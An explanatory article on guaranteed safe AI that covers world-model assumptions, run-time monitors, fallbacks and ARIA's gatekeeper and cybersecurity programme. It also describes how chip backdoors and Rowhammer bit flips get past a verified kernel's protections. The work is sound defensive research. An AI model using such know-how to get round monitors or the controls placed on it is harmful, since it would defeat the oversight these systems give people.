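# World-model assumptions behind AI safety guarantees: how they are stated, monitored and violated

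## What a safety proof covers and what it takes for granted

A safety proof is a mathematical argument that a system will stay within set limits, for example that a robot will never run into a wall or that two aircraft will never come too close. Platzer's *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes such work on ground robots, railway systems and ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system. More recently, several groups have proposed making advanced AI safe in the same way, including Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024).

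A test drive shows only what a robot did on that drive, while a proof covers every run that the mathematical model allows, and there may be infinitely many. But the proof is about the equations somebody wrote to describe the rubber tyres and the concrete floor, not about the tyres and floor themselves. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) states that formal verification either finds the bugs in a model or shows that it has none, but "cannot show whether or not the model is realistic".

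Platzer makes the same point with a textbook exercise in the field, a proof about a bouncing ball. If you rename the file from "bouncing-ball" to "car" and run the proof again, it still succeeds, but this doesn't make any car safer.

### A vehicle that has to stop in time

A vehicle drives straight towards an obstacle at v = 10 m/s. Every T = 0.1 s, its controller chooses either to hold the speed until the next choice or to brake, which reduces the speed at a rate of b = 6 m/s². How close can the vehicle get to the obstacle before it has to brake?

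Mitsch and colleagues give a formula for the general case, in which the vehicle may also accelerate. For a vehicle that never accelerates, it reduces to a short sum. The controller may hold the speed only while the distance to the obstacle is greater than

vT + v²/(2b)

The term vT is the distance the vehicle covers before its controller can act again, here 1 m. The term v²/(2b) is the braking distance, here 8.3 m. Together they come to 9.3 m.

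The proof that this is enough relies on the margin, which is the distance to the obstacle minus the current braking distance, or d − v²/(2b). Holding the speed for one interval reduces the margin by at most vT, and the controller may do that only when the margin is larger than vT, so the margin stays positive. Braking at rate b leaves the margin unchanged, because the distance to the obstacle and the braking distance shrink by the same amount. A vehicle that starts with a positive margin therefore always has one, so its distance to the obstacle is always positive too. Mitsch and colleagues used a theorem prover (a program for constructing and checking proofs) to prove the harder version, with acceleration and curved paths, for every positive value of b.

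### The parts of a guarantee

The equations of motion, the assumption that the obstacle doesn't move, and the values of T and b make up the *world model*, a mathematical description of how a system's environment behaves and responds to the system's actions. Dalrymple and colleagues ask only for as much detail as the safety question and the system's use require, which is very little for a vehicle near a wall. For an AI system that diagnoses patients, they list a model of the human body, which would need far more detail.

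The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. For the vehicle, the distance to the obstacle must stay above zero. A specification can permit more than one expects. If obstacles can move, no controller can stop one from driving into a parked robot, so Mitsch and colleagues also prove a weaker property, passive safety, which means that the robot is standing still if a collision happens. The robot may still have stopped where an oncoming vehicle could not avoid it.

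A *verifier* is a program that checks whether a system meets the specification relative to the world model. A *certificate* is an object, such as a proof, that a simple program can check to confirm that the system does. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and some plans for AI rely on that difference. *Provably safe systems* (2023), a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, would have a powerful AI search for the proof, while people would need to understand only the specification and the checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code. For the vehicle, the formula for the margin can serve as the certificate. A program only has to confirm that the margin starts out positive, that no permitted action uses it up, and that a positive margin implies a positive distance. Control engineers call a function with this role a barrier function. Even a reliable checker only compares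 formulas, so it cannot test whether the world model matches the real floor.

That is where assumptions come in. An *assumption* is a condition, capable of being false, under which a result about the model carries over to the real system. Even the small vehicle needs quite a few:

- The brakes deliver at least 6 m/s² on this floor.
- The controller runs at least every 0.1 s.
- The obstacle stays where it is.
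- The sensors report speed and distance correctly.
- Nothing speeds the vehicle up, such as a downward slope.

An assumption, as the term is used here, must be capable of being false. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected assumptions from 104 research papers for *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* They left out statements to the effect that the environment behaves reasonably, because nothing could count as violating them.

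A modeller who distrusts a single number can replace it with an *uncertainty set*, a range of behaviours that the world model allows. Instead of fixing b at 6 m/s², the model might allow anything from 3 to 6, and the proof then has to work for the worst value in that range. The same works for probabilities. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, point out that a model learned from finite data will almost certainly not match the true environment exactly. It is therefore worth testing whether reality lies inside the set, but not whether it exactly matches a single learned model.

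A *monitor* is a program that compares observations with an assumption during operation and raises an alarm when they disagree. For the vehicle, a monitor could compare the speed lost in each braking manoeuvre with the loss that b = 6 m/s² predicts. Measurements are noisy, so an alarm will sometimes go off even when the assumption holds. The chance of this is the *false-alarm probability*, α. Kurečka and colleagues require α to bound the chance of a false alarm over the whole run, however long it lasts. This is much stricter than a bound on each check. A monitor that checked ten times a second, with a one per cent chance of a false alarm each time, would raise one about every ten seconds.

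Detecting a failed assumption and responding to it also take time. The *detection delay* runs from the failure to the alarm, and the *response time* from the alarm until the system is in a safe state. The response depends on the *fallback*, a simpler controller or procedure that takes over after an alarm and needs weaker assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch this arrangement for a self-driving car. Monitors check whether the car is still within its *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, weather and speeds its makers designed it for. If it is not, a backup system takes over, with fewer safety rules to keep and weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

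### From the model to the real vehicle

Li and colleagues express the link between proof and reality in a single formula. They describe a situation by four things: the real system w, the environment e in which it operates, the model m, and the material x that went into the design beforehand, such as training data or calibration logs. An *abstract guarantee*, Ĝ, is a claim about m and x alone. A theorem prover can settle it before anyone has built a vehicle. An *operational guarantee*, G, is a claim about w and e, and events on the floor can refute it. An assumption A is a claim about all four together, u = (w, e, m, x), because it concerns the fit between the model and the world. The transfer rule is then

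(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

where ⊨ stands for "satisfies". In words: if the model has the abstract guarantee, and if the assumption holds for this pairing of model and reality, then the real system has the operational guarantee.

If the vehicle moves from a warehouse to a wet loading ramp, e changes, and A may become false even though nobody has changed the software, the model or the proof. Li and colleagues give the example of "no distribution shift", a common assumption for systems that learn from data. It requires that sensor data in operation follow the same statistical pattern as the data the designers used. A guarantee calibrated on summer roads depends on this assumption, which can fail in winter.

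The two conditions on the left of the rule need different kinds of support. A proof is enough to establish Ĝ, but A is partly about the physical world, so supporting it also takes measurements, tests and engineering judgement. Platzer describes this as the difference between building the model right and building the right model. People can set out the proof and the other evidence in a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A includes everything the transfer requires, so a violated assumption can break the transfer whether or not anyone wrote it down.

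### When the floor is slippery

Suppose the vehicle drives onto a wet patch where its tyres grip half as well, so b falls to 3 m/s². The braking distance doubles to 16.7 m, and adding the 1 m travelled during the reaction time brings the total to 17.7 m. This is 1.9 times the dry total, which is not extreme, since the Highway Code's *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)* teaches British drivers to expect stopping distances in the wet to be at least double those on dry roads.

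The same proof is correct for both floors, because the theorem holds for every positive braking power b. Someone then has to choose a value for b. Mitsch and colleagues mention that it can come from the minimum specification of the brakes or from the braking power that the vehicle can achieve on the current terrain. The specification is more convenient, but anyone who uses it is also assuming something about the floor, probably without noticing.

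If a vehicle is on the wet patch and still works with 9.3 m, its abstract guarantee is intact, but A is false, so the transfer rule no longer yields any conclusion about G. Li and colleagues write that such guarantees "remain abstract and disconnected from the reality". The vehicle may well be fine, but the proof doesn't establish whether it will be. If it starts to brake 30 m from the obstacle, it stops with plenty of room. If the controller holds the speed until the obstacle is 9.3 m away, the vehicle rolls on for another metre, brakes over the remaining 8.3 m, and hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s.

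A safety guarantee can still hold when one of its assumptions is false. In Platzer's model of a bouncing ball, the ball loses no speed when it bounces, and the theorem is that it always stays between the ground and its starting height. Real balls bounce lower each time, so they stay below their starting height anyway. A monitor built from the model would still raise an alarm, because the observed bounces do not fit it. So it is a little misleading when Li and colleagues introduce an assumption as a "necessary condition" for a guarantee to hold. The assumption is necessary for the argument, but their own rule leaves open whether the guarantee holds without it.

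Designers could assume 3 m/s² from the start. Mitsch and colleagues prove a similar result, in which the effective braking power may drop to a known fraction of its normal value at any moment, as when a robot speeds up on good ground and then has to brake on slippery ground. But the weaker assumption lowers the permitted speed. With 9.3 m of clear floor ahead, a vehicle that allows for b = 3 m/s² may drive at 7.2 m/s at most, compared with 10 m/s for one that assumes stronger braking. Even the weaker assumption would fail on a sheet of ice.

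However carefully someone has checked the proof, a guarantee like the vehicle's therefore leaves three questions open: which conditions it depends on, including unwritten ones; how anyone would detect that one of them had failed; and what still holds before the failure is detected.

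## Guaranteed safe AI and proofs relative to a world model

The vehicle's proof is short because its world model contains only one obstacle, one speed and one number for the brakes. Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees of the same form for AI systems that drive cars, translate software or manage data centres, and eventually for systems more intelligent than people. They call this family of approaches *guaranteed safe AI*. Their position paper, written by seventeen researchers, offers a common architecture and a research plan but no working system.

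The case for guaranteed safe AI starts from the limits of testing. Testers spent several months on ChatGPT before its release, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day.

### What each component takes in and puts out

In the paper's formal definition, a guaranteed safe system has four parts:

- The *policy* π is the AI system, described only by its behaviour. It takes everything the system has observed and done so far and returns probabilities for its next action.
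- The world model m takes a state of the world and an action. It returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system will observe. If the set has only one member, the model commits to exact probabilities. Otherwise it is an uncertainty set.
- The safety specification ψ takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1, such as the highest probability of a collision that the model allows.
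- The verifier V takes the same policy and world model and returns a range of values for ψ(π, m).

The system counts as guaranteed safe if V(π, m) lies within a permissible set. Suppose a city accepts delivery robots whose chance of a collision is below 1 in 10,000 per year. If the verifier returns the range from 0 to 1 in 50,000, the robot passes. If it returns the range from 0 to 1 in 1,000, the robot fails, even though its true figure may be tiny, because the verifier hasn't ruled out the bad values. Some verifiers can keep running and narrow the range over time. (The formula in the appendix has the range growing instead, which is presumably a slip.)

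The verifier needs a world model to prove claims about outcomes. Without one, it can only check how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, for example that a small change to a photograph never changes the label an image classifier gives it. It cannot prove "no collisions", because collisions depend on brakes, floors and pedestrians as well as on the system's outputs.

All four parts, including the AI system, are mathematical objects. Only the conditions that Dalrymple and colleagues attach to them connect them to the real world. The specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation, and the verifier should provide a quantitative guarantee. The world model should cover all future effects of the system and its environment that matter to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. This last condition is an assumption, which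 the verifier cannot check because it receives only the model.

The paper also ranks verifiers from level 0 to level 10. Levels 1 to 5 are kinds of testing. The authors want at least level 8, where a verifier can report, after a finite time, how much it has left uncovered. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to read and check. The vehicle's proof would probably qualify for level 10, but the vehicle still hit the obstacle on the wet patch.

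### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models separately, by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The levels also differ in where the assumptions are and who could inspect them.

| Level | What serves as the world model | Where the assumptions sit | Who could inspect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | In the training data and the design of the AI system | Nobody directly |
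| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | In the simulator's weights and training data | Testers can compare predictions with reality, but cannot read the assumptions |
| 2 | A machine-learned model that generates causal models | In the credence it gives to each causal model | Scientists can check whether it gives enough credence to models they already trust |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-made | In written variables, causal links and probabilities | Experts in the domain, who audit all of it |
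| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | In the laws and the starting conditions | Physicists for the laws, a proof checker for the derivation, and whoever measures the starting conditions |
| 5 | Nothing, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Nowhere in a model of the world | Anyone who can read the specification |

Suppose a company trains a level 1 simulator on data from a warehouse during a dry summer. The simulator's predictions then depend on the floor being dry, but this assumption isn't written down anywhere in the simulator. A tester may notice in November that the predictions are off without knowing why. In a level 3 model, the floor's grip is an explicit parameter, and an expert can ask where its value came from. The expert may still overlook a cause that the model omits.

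The authors point out that even a perfect model of physics, as in Level 4, would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells that someone has to observe. Level 5 avoids this problem by covering only specifications that can be met in every possible world. A sorting program can meet its specification in this way, at least if one ignores the computer it runs on, but the vehicle can't because its brakes don't work in some possible worlds.

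Designers can mix levels within a system, for example by using a stronger model for the machinery than for the people around it. The paper places models that engineers write by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. But these models often contain measured values, such as the vehicle's b, that nobody has derived from physical laws, so most of them seem closer to level 3 by the paper's own definitions.

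### Leaving things out safely

Nobody can compute a warehouse from its atoms, so every usable model leaves things out. A *sound abstraction* is a simplified model that may be vague but never excludes anything that the detailed system can do. Let f be one step of the detailed system, g one step of the simplified model, and r the translation from detailed states to simplified ones. With the operations written in the order in which they happen, the condition is

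f ∘ r ⪯ r ∘ g

where ⪯ means, roughly, "stays within". If the detailed system takes a step and you then translate the result, you must end up within what the simplified model allows when you translate first and let the model take the step.

The same vehicle is now moving at 10 m/s, and the model allows any braking rate from 3 to 6 m/s². After 0.1 s of braking, the model puts the speed between 9.4 and 9.7 m/s. If the floor gives 4.5 m/s², the actual speed is 9.55 m/s. The model didn't predict that exact speed, but anything a verifier has proved for the whole range still holds for it. On ice that gives only 1 m/s², the speed is 9.9 m/s, which is outside the range, so the proof no longer applies.

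To be sound, a world model has to allow everything that can really happen, but if it allows too much, the verifier can't prove anything useful. For example, if the braking rate may be anything from 0 to 6 m/s², the model covers ice too, but in the worst case the brakes do nothing, so the verifier can't approve any vehicle that drives towards an obstacle.

If f is another mathematical model, such as a law of friction, soundness is a theorem that a program can check, but if f is the physical floor itself, soundness is an assumption that someone has to test by measuring the floor.

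### People and other unpredictable systems

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, and they remark that such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They suggest using a *nondeterministic* model instead, which lists the behaviours a person might show without assigning probabilities to them. The verifier then has to confirm that the specification holds for every listed behaviour.

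Suppose the obstacle in front of the vehicle is a person who may walk towards it at up to 2 m/s. From 10 m/s, the vehicle needs 0.1 s to react and 1.67 s to brake, and in that time the person can cover 3.5 m. Adding this to the earlier 9.3 m gives 12.9 m. A vehicle that brakes at that distance will have stopped before they meet, whether the person walks, hesitates or turns round. The model assumes only that nobody comes towards the vehicle faster than 2 m/s, and does not predict what the person will do. Someone running for a bus would violate this assumption.

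A probabilistic model might include the assumption that one person in a thousand walks towards the vehicle. It would permit shorter distances but could fail on a day when a school class visits, whereas the nondeterministic model would still hold as long as the children didn't run.

This works well for the vehicle because bodies have a top speed. The corresponding limit for a chatbot that gives advice is less clear. Whether advice causes harm depends on what people do with it, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a robust specification would require a very detailed world model. A set containing everything a person might do after reading the advice would be sound, but a verifier could prove very little with it.

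### Checking the model during operation

The authors don't expect a world model to stay accurate. They write that designers' assumptions "may hold only part of the time", and in a footnote they recommend assuming that conditions will shift, partly because powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations. They therefore want people to be able to audit or monitor the relevant parts of the model at run time.

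If a monitor detects signs that the world model is inaccurate, the operators' infrastructure could disable the AI system. Simply switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so their self-driving example includes a backup system.

They also suggest giving guarantees an expiry date. Developers would verify a system for a limited period, and the system would shut down or switch to a safe mode unless they verified it again before the period ended. This makes the verifier's work easier. It should also help with the assumptions, because "the brakes will work" is much easier to defend for the next hour than for the next ten years.

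The paper covers all this in only a few paragraphs. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a "rapid automatic response" when observations contradict the model, but do not work out how to turn an assumption into a check, how many false alarms are tolerable or how late an alarm may come.

### Learned models with a measured error

When a machine has learned the world model, its users need to know how wrong the model might be. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, points to recent methods that estimate an *abstraction error* while an agent learns a simplified model of its surroundings. This error bounds how far the model's behaviour can differ from that of the real environment. In the simplest case, a verifier could add the error to the risk calculated from the model. If the model gives a 1 per cent chance of a collision and the error is at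 most 2 percentage points, the real chance is at most 3 per cent.

According to Delgrange, current estimates of this kind are also conservative and often static, in that they assume that the data keep following the same distribution or that the agent has already explored everywhere. In Delgrange's example, a warehouse delivery robot trains mostly in the main corridor and then discovers a rarely used shortcut that promises a high reward. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the training data contain no forklifts there, but forklifts do use it.

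A low average error can hide this. Suppose 1 per cent of the training data come from the shortcut, and the model is always wrong there and always right elsewhere. Its average error is only 1 per cent, but once the robot prefers the shortcut, it makes every trip through the part of the warehouse where the model is wrong. An agent that searches the model for the best route is more likely to choose one with an overlooked danger, because that route looks better in the model than it is.

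Delgrange proposes updating the error estimates for each place as the agent moves around, and having the verifier mark poorly explored routes as uncertified. An existing technique called safe policy improvement is a step towards this. It keeps every world model that is consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement under all of them. This set of models resembles the set of allowed behaviours for a pedestrian, except that it comes from data. So far the technique needs a lot of data and doesn't scale to large, general environments. Delgrange's paper appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas, and the combined system it describes is still a proposal.

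### ARIA's gatekeeper

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build something like the whole architecture. The founding thesis of its programme, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), describes a *gatekeeper*, an AI system that makes sure another AI system operates only within agreed limits. Simplified, the workflow is:

1. AI models help human experts to write a mathematical model of the surroundings in which the system will operate, along with specifications of safety and success.
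2. A training process adapts a powerful AI model into a neural network that does the task and is easy to verify.
3. Another AI model searches for a proof that this network, operating in the modelled surroundings, keeps the probability of harm below a bound. It puts out a certificate.
4. A proof checker, whose own correctness someone has formally verified, checks the certificate before anyone deploys the network.

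During operation, people would use a monitoring interface to check whether incoming data are consistent with the world model, especially with the claims about it in the safety proof. There would also be a backup policy.

The checker would reject a bad proof, but the world model has no such checker. Dalrymple therefore wants teams of people to audit the model, since it is the "root of trust" for the certification. This conflicts somewhat with the thesis's plan to pursue world models at levels 2 to 4, because at level 2 scientists only compare a learned model with a few of their own.

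The thesis also proposed starting in fields where the science is largely settled and small differences in the starting conditions don't greatly change the forecast. Its examples included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and optimising clinical trials. Successful demonstrations in these fields were meant to help build a consensus that the world should use powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees.

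### From machine learning to tools and cybersecurity

ARIA had planned to give £18m to a single organisation for the machine-learning part of this work, but it stopped the selection in late 2025. In an interview published by ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than expected, and that many of the abilities ARIA wanted to pay for would probably arrive anyway.

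Nora Ammann, who has since taken over as programme director, set out the new course in May 2026 in a revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. Under this plan, the £18m goes to open-source languages and software that AI agents can use to produce proofs and people can use to review them. Some of the theory teams on ARIA's *Funded projects* page work on languages for soundly over-approximating many kinds of real system. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow less likely than before, and makes cybersecurity the first area of application.

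ARIA also dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems. It explains on the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, that the original plan depended on a hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that events have falsified this hypothesis. A gatekeeper offers little protection against someone who can run an equally powerful model without one.

Proofs have become much easier to produce. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20m call for cybersecurity projects, notes that verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, or fewer than two lines per person per working day. The call also cites a 2025 benchmark in which ordinary language models wrote programs and proofs of their correctness. They succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in the programming language Dafny and 27 per cent in Lean, another language for machine-checked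 proofs. AI systems have since produced machine-checked proofs of major theorems.

Modelling has not become easier as quickly as proof search has. Ammann concludes that, as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people need to understand and audit these with particular care. In a letter to prospective applicants, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, she adds that getting the specs and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

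This is easier in cybersecurity, because an attacker who can only send bits through a wire has a limited set of options, and in principle one can describe them all. But ARIA's model leaves out phishing, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels, such as a chip's power consumption. ARIA estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of cyberattack costs don't involve phishing, other social engineering or supply chains. So even if every proof succeeded, well over half of the damage would come through routes outside the model. ARIA acknowledges this and recommends other defences for those routes.

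The call also provides for a red team of independent experts who attack each verified system, partly because the parts of a system that are trusted without proof may contain "assumptions that fail in deployment". In each eight-week cycle, the developers build and verify for six weeks, the red team attacks for one, and the last week is for review. By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, and in December it was still inviting proposals on a rolling basis, according to its funding page, *Safeguarded AI*.

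### Is the world too complex to model?

One objection is that no model can adequately represent weather, markets and human beings. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can and should include its own uncertainty, so that an unreliable model gives a weaker guarantee rather than a false one. This works only for uncertainty the modeller recognises. A modeller who never considered water on the floor will assume too narrow a range for the brakes, and the guarantee will not look any weaker.

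They also argue that the most worrying AI systems are those that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if an AI system can predict the world well enough to do this, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This conclusion may not follow.

A verifier needs a more complete world model than a planner does, because it has to rule out every route that leads to harm, while a planner only has to find one route that works. The AI system's own model of the world may also consist of weights that nobody can read, which would put it at level 1.

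Their best reply is that every strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and "a world model simply makes these assumptions explicit". For example, a company might test a self-driving car over a million miles and conclude that it rarely fails. That conclusion assumes that other drivers will keep behaving as they did during the test, but the authors note that people may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. A proof would need a similar assumption, but it would be written in the model, where a regulator could challenge it. This advantage applies mostly to models that people can read, so it is strongest from level 3 upwards, and it doesn't extend to assumptions that nobody wrote down.

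The paper goes further and suggests that presumably no method can ensure safety in a situation that nobody can model accurately enough. This is plausible if "ensure" means "prove". But systems can be safe without a proof, and theory can still make them much safer. By the paper's figures, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, so most stood. Better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

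The complexity objection is therefore stronger against the wider ambitions of guaranteed safe AI than against its use in well-understood fields. The 2024 thesis partly concedes this by looking for applications where the science is settled and the outcome is predictable.

### Why monitor a system that has a guarantee?

Some critics argue that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless, so anyone who installs a monitor is admitting that the guarantee isn't real.

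This criticism confuses the abstract guarantee with the operational one. The proof establishes that the car is safe if the assumptions hold, and the monitor checks whether they hold. Further proofs about the same model would not remove the need for the monitor, because they would add no information about the road. The critics would be right about a level 5 guarantee, which makes no assumptions about the world and so leaves nothing to monitor, but a car can't have that kind of guarantee.

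The objection is stronger against the word "guaranteed". Once a car has a monitor and a backup system, the claim about the real car has two parts: the car is safe while the assumptions hold, and when one fails, the alarm comes early enough for the backup system to cope. The second part depends on the sensors, the speed of the alarm and the backup system's own assumptions, and a proof about the main controller covers none of these. A developer who has only that proof and advertises the car as guaranteed safe on the road is claiming more than the proof shows.

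## Verified hardware and software, and Bayesian bounds on harm

The proof about the vehicle's controller, which is a program, assumes that the computer runs it correctly. Some proposals aim to remove such assumptions by proving that the software, and eventually the chips, are correct too. Others use many models of the world at once, because nobody knows which one is right.

### Provably compliant systems

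In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro use the term *provably compliant system* for anything that provably meets a formal specification, whether it is a chip, a program or a social arrangement. They want to stack such systems, starting with the hardware:

1. Tamper-resistant chips run only programs that meet the chips' specification.
2. Each program comes with a proof that it meets this specification, and a checker confirms the proof before the program runs.
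3. *Provable contracts*, which are rules that secure hardware enforces, decide whether a device may act. A DNA synthesis machine, for example, would refuse to operate without a proof of safety.
4. Further contracts control who may change the rules, for example through a vote.

In this scheme, a program's author doesn't have to be trustworthy, because even a hostile AI couldn't prove a false theorem about the program it wrote. The chips block unproven code, a restriction that Tegmark and Omohundro compare to a law of physics.

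Someone might physically open or alter the chips, though, so the plan includes sensors for temperature, electric fields, pressure and other signs of an attack. When they detect one, the chip erases its cryptographic keys so that the attacker can't use it to approve anything. (This also gives vandals an easy way to disable a device.) The sensors can therefore detect when the assumption that nobody has tampered with the chip fails, provided that the attack affects something they measure.

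Some attacks give a chip's users very little to observe before they succeed. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a back door that consists of one extra capacitor, hidden in a chip during manufacture. Each time a rare instruction runs, the capacitor gains a little charge, until it opens the back door. The defence against such an attack has to come from protecting and inspecting the manufacturing process.

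Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that there is no alternative to proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in all models has a proof. They conclude that, because computers have a finite number of states, a safety property without a proof must be possible to violate, and a powerful enough AI may find out how. This argument is about the mathematical description of a computer, and real attackers can look for effects that the description leaves out. Tegmark and Omohundro list bounding the error between a physical device and its description as an unsolved problem.

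Much of the hardware also remains to be built. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what matters most in AI security. A tamper-proof module for protecting AI models ranked eighth, and formal verification of security properties ranked ninth.

### seL4's list of assumptions

Software already has a good example in seL4, a verified operating-system kernel that controls which programs can use which parts of a computer's memory. Its developers have proved that its C code does what the specification requires, and on some processors the proof extends to the machine code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what they have not proved. The table gives the main assumptions and the traces that a violation might leave.

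| Assumption | What would make it false | Possible trace in operation |
|---|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code are correct | A programming error | Usually none until the error causes a fault |
| About 1,200 lines of boot code start the kernel in a correct state | A programming error, or someone replacing the code | A checksum reveals replaced code, but not an original error |
| The hardware behaves as the formal model predicts | A defect, overheating or tampering | Temperature readings and counts of memory errors |
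| Devices don't overwrite the kernel's memory | A faulty driver or a malicious device | Blocked accesses, if the computer can restrict its devices |
| The model includes every channel through which secrets can leak | A program that infers a secret from timing | Usually none |

The fourth assumption concerns direct memory access. A network card, for example, may write incoming data straight into memory, bypassing the kernel's checks. According to a reply on the seL4 mailing list, the kernel can't in general prevent this, so people who build on seL4 have to validate the assumption for their own system. They can leave out such devices, verify the drivers, or use a hardware unit that limits which memory each device can reach.

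The developers know that the last assumption is false, because the model doesn't include timing. The proof that secrets don't leak is still valid, but only for the channels in the model. The other proofs don't need this assumption.

They also acknowledge that the proof for virtual memory, the mechanism that separates programs from each other, depends on a list of conditions that people drew up, and that the proof checker can't detect a missing one. So relying on even a very good list of assumptions partly means trusting that it is complete.

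Still, the list lets an auditor concentrate on some 1,500 lines of code and a few questions about the hardware instead of reading the whole kernel.

### Rowhammer: memory that changes without a write

Main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks, so the computer refreshes it, typically every 64 milliseconds. The capacitors are arranged in rows, and every access to one row slightly disturbs its neighbours. If a program accesses the same row hundreds of thousands of times between two refreshes, bits in the neighbouring rows can flip.

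This effect is called *Rowhammer*. In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) produced such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A year later, researchers at Google used the effect to give an ordinary program control of a Linux computer.

A software proof normally assumes that memory keeps its contents until something writes to it. Suppose an untrusted program on a verified kernel repeatedly reads memory it is allowed to read. On some memory chips, this can flip bits in the next row, where the kernel stores the table that determines which memory the program can access. If the right bit flips, the program can write to memory it was not allowed to access, even though the kernel's code followed its specification and the program never made a forbidden request. The proof is still correct, but the real system may not be secure because its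 memory violates the proof's assumption.

The seL4 developers make the same point about cosmic rays, which can also change memory. But cosmic rays strike at random, so a designer can estimate how often they cause errors and perhaps accept the risk. An attacker can choose when and where to use Rowhammer, so a low natural error rate doesn't limit the risk of attack.

Rowhammer can leave a trace in error-correcting memory, which repairs single flipped bits and counts the repairs. A monitor could raise an alarm when the count jumps. However, the memory may fail to detect the error if several bits in the same word flip together, and cheaper memory often has no such counter.

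*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's objection that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Rowhammer didn't require any new physics, because engineers already knew that capacitors leak and that neighbouring circuits disturb each other, but the models used in software proofs leave these effects out.

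### Stating where the proof stops

In a stack of verified systems, a proof about one layer can justify an assumption of the layer above, but it adds assumptions of its own. The cybersecurity call that Ammann runs at ARIA requires applicants to list the assumptions that would remain and the parts they trust without proof. They must also describe the attacker they have in mind, the exact properties they will prove, and whether the proof is about source code, machine code or something in between. ARIA won't fund vague or inflated claims, and it requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs so that others can inspect them.

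One of the call's examples is a server for SSH, a protocol for logging in to computers remotely. The proof would cover an attacker who sends arbitrary bytes to the server, and it would assume that the cryptographic routines and the operating-system kernel are correct. A kernel like seL4 could support the second assumption, but the combined system would still depend on the memory chips.

In another example, every output of an AI system has to pass a series of checks before it can affect the outside world. The proof would show that no output can bypass the checks, but not that the checks recognise a harmful output, which is a much harder problem because it requires a model of the world.

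### A bound from many theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study how to judge an action when nobody knows which model of the world is right. Their proposed *guardrail* uses many *theories*, each a probabilistic model of the world with an initial weight, its *prior*. As data come in, theories that predicted the data well gain weight and the others lose it, and the updated weight is called the *posterior*. The guardrail rejects an action if any sufficiently plausible theory gives it too high a probability of harm. It is a verifier in the sense of guaranteed safe AI, except that it judges one action at a time.

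Suppose the vehicle's controller wants to hold its speed, and the guardrail has three theories about the floor:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of a collision under this theory |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 0.1% |
| Damp | 8% | 5% |
| Icy | 2% | 90% |

The weighted average is 2.3 per cent. If the limit is 3 per cent, a guardrail that uses the average lets the vehicle continue, even though the risk is enormous if the floor is icy.

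The cautious guardrail uses the highest risk among the plausible theories instead. It ranks the theories from most to least likely and counts a theory as plausible if its posterior is at least a fraction k of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. With k = 0.05, it keeps "dry" and "damp" but drops "icy". The highest remaining risk is 5 per cent, so it rejects the action. With k = 0.01, it also keeps "icy", and its risk estimate rises to 90 per cent.

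Let τ* be the true theory, P(τ*) its prior, and δ the chance of failure that the designer accepts. The theorem is that if k < δ · P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | τ*, data, action) ≤ max P(harm | τ, data, action) over all kept theories τ

for every action at every point in time. In other words, the real risk is never higher than the highest risk that a kept theory predicts.

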